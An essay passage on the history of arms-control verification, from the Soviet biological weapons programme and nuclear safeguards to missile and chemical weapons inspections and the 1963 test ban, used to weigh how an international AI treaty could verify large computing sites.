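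In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, gave the first detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 Russia's president admitted to the programme, which had violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale for well over a decade.

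Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violators and expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Governments would very likely make the same argument against AI inspections. Their case would be weaker for now, because a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, while a 100-megawatt computing site is hard to mistake for much else. But each fall in the computing needed for AI development makes the sites harder to identify.

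Nuclear safeguards are much stronger, but they largely exempt the five recognised weapons states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept international inspections of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five weapons states choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keep their military sites closed. This arrangement can work because the treaty recognises that those five have nuclear weapons and is meant to stop other states from getting them. Under an AI treaty on the same pattern, inspectors would check every state except the United States and China, the two most likely to run the project the treaty was meant to prevent.

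Inspectors also missed a great deal at first, even in states that had accepted full safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly to check the material Iraq declared. States then agreed on a stronger protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but joining it is voluntary.

Military sites can be opened to foreign inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside each other's missile plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though the host may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No state has ever demanded one, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would embarrass the state that asked for it and invite a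 demand in return.

States have also settled for banning only what they could detect. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The number mattered because seismologists could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, but the two sides never agreed on one. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, which they could detect from a distance, and both went on testing underground until the early 1990s.
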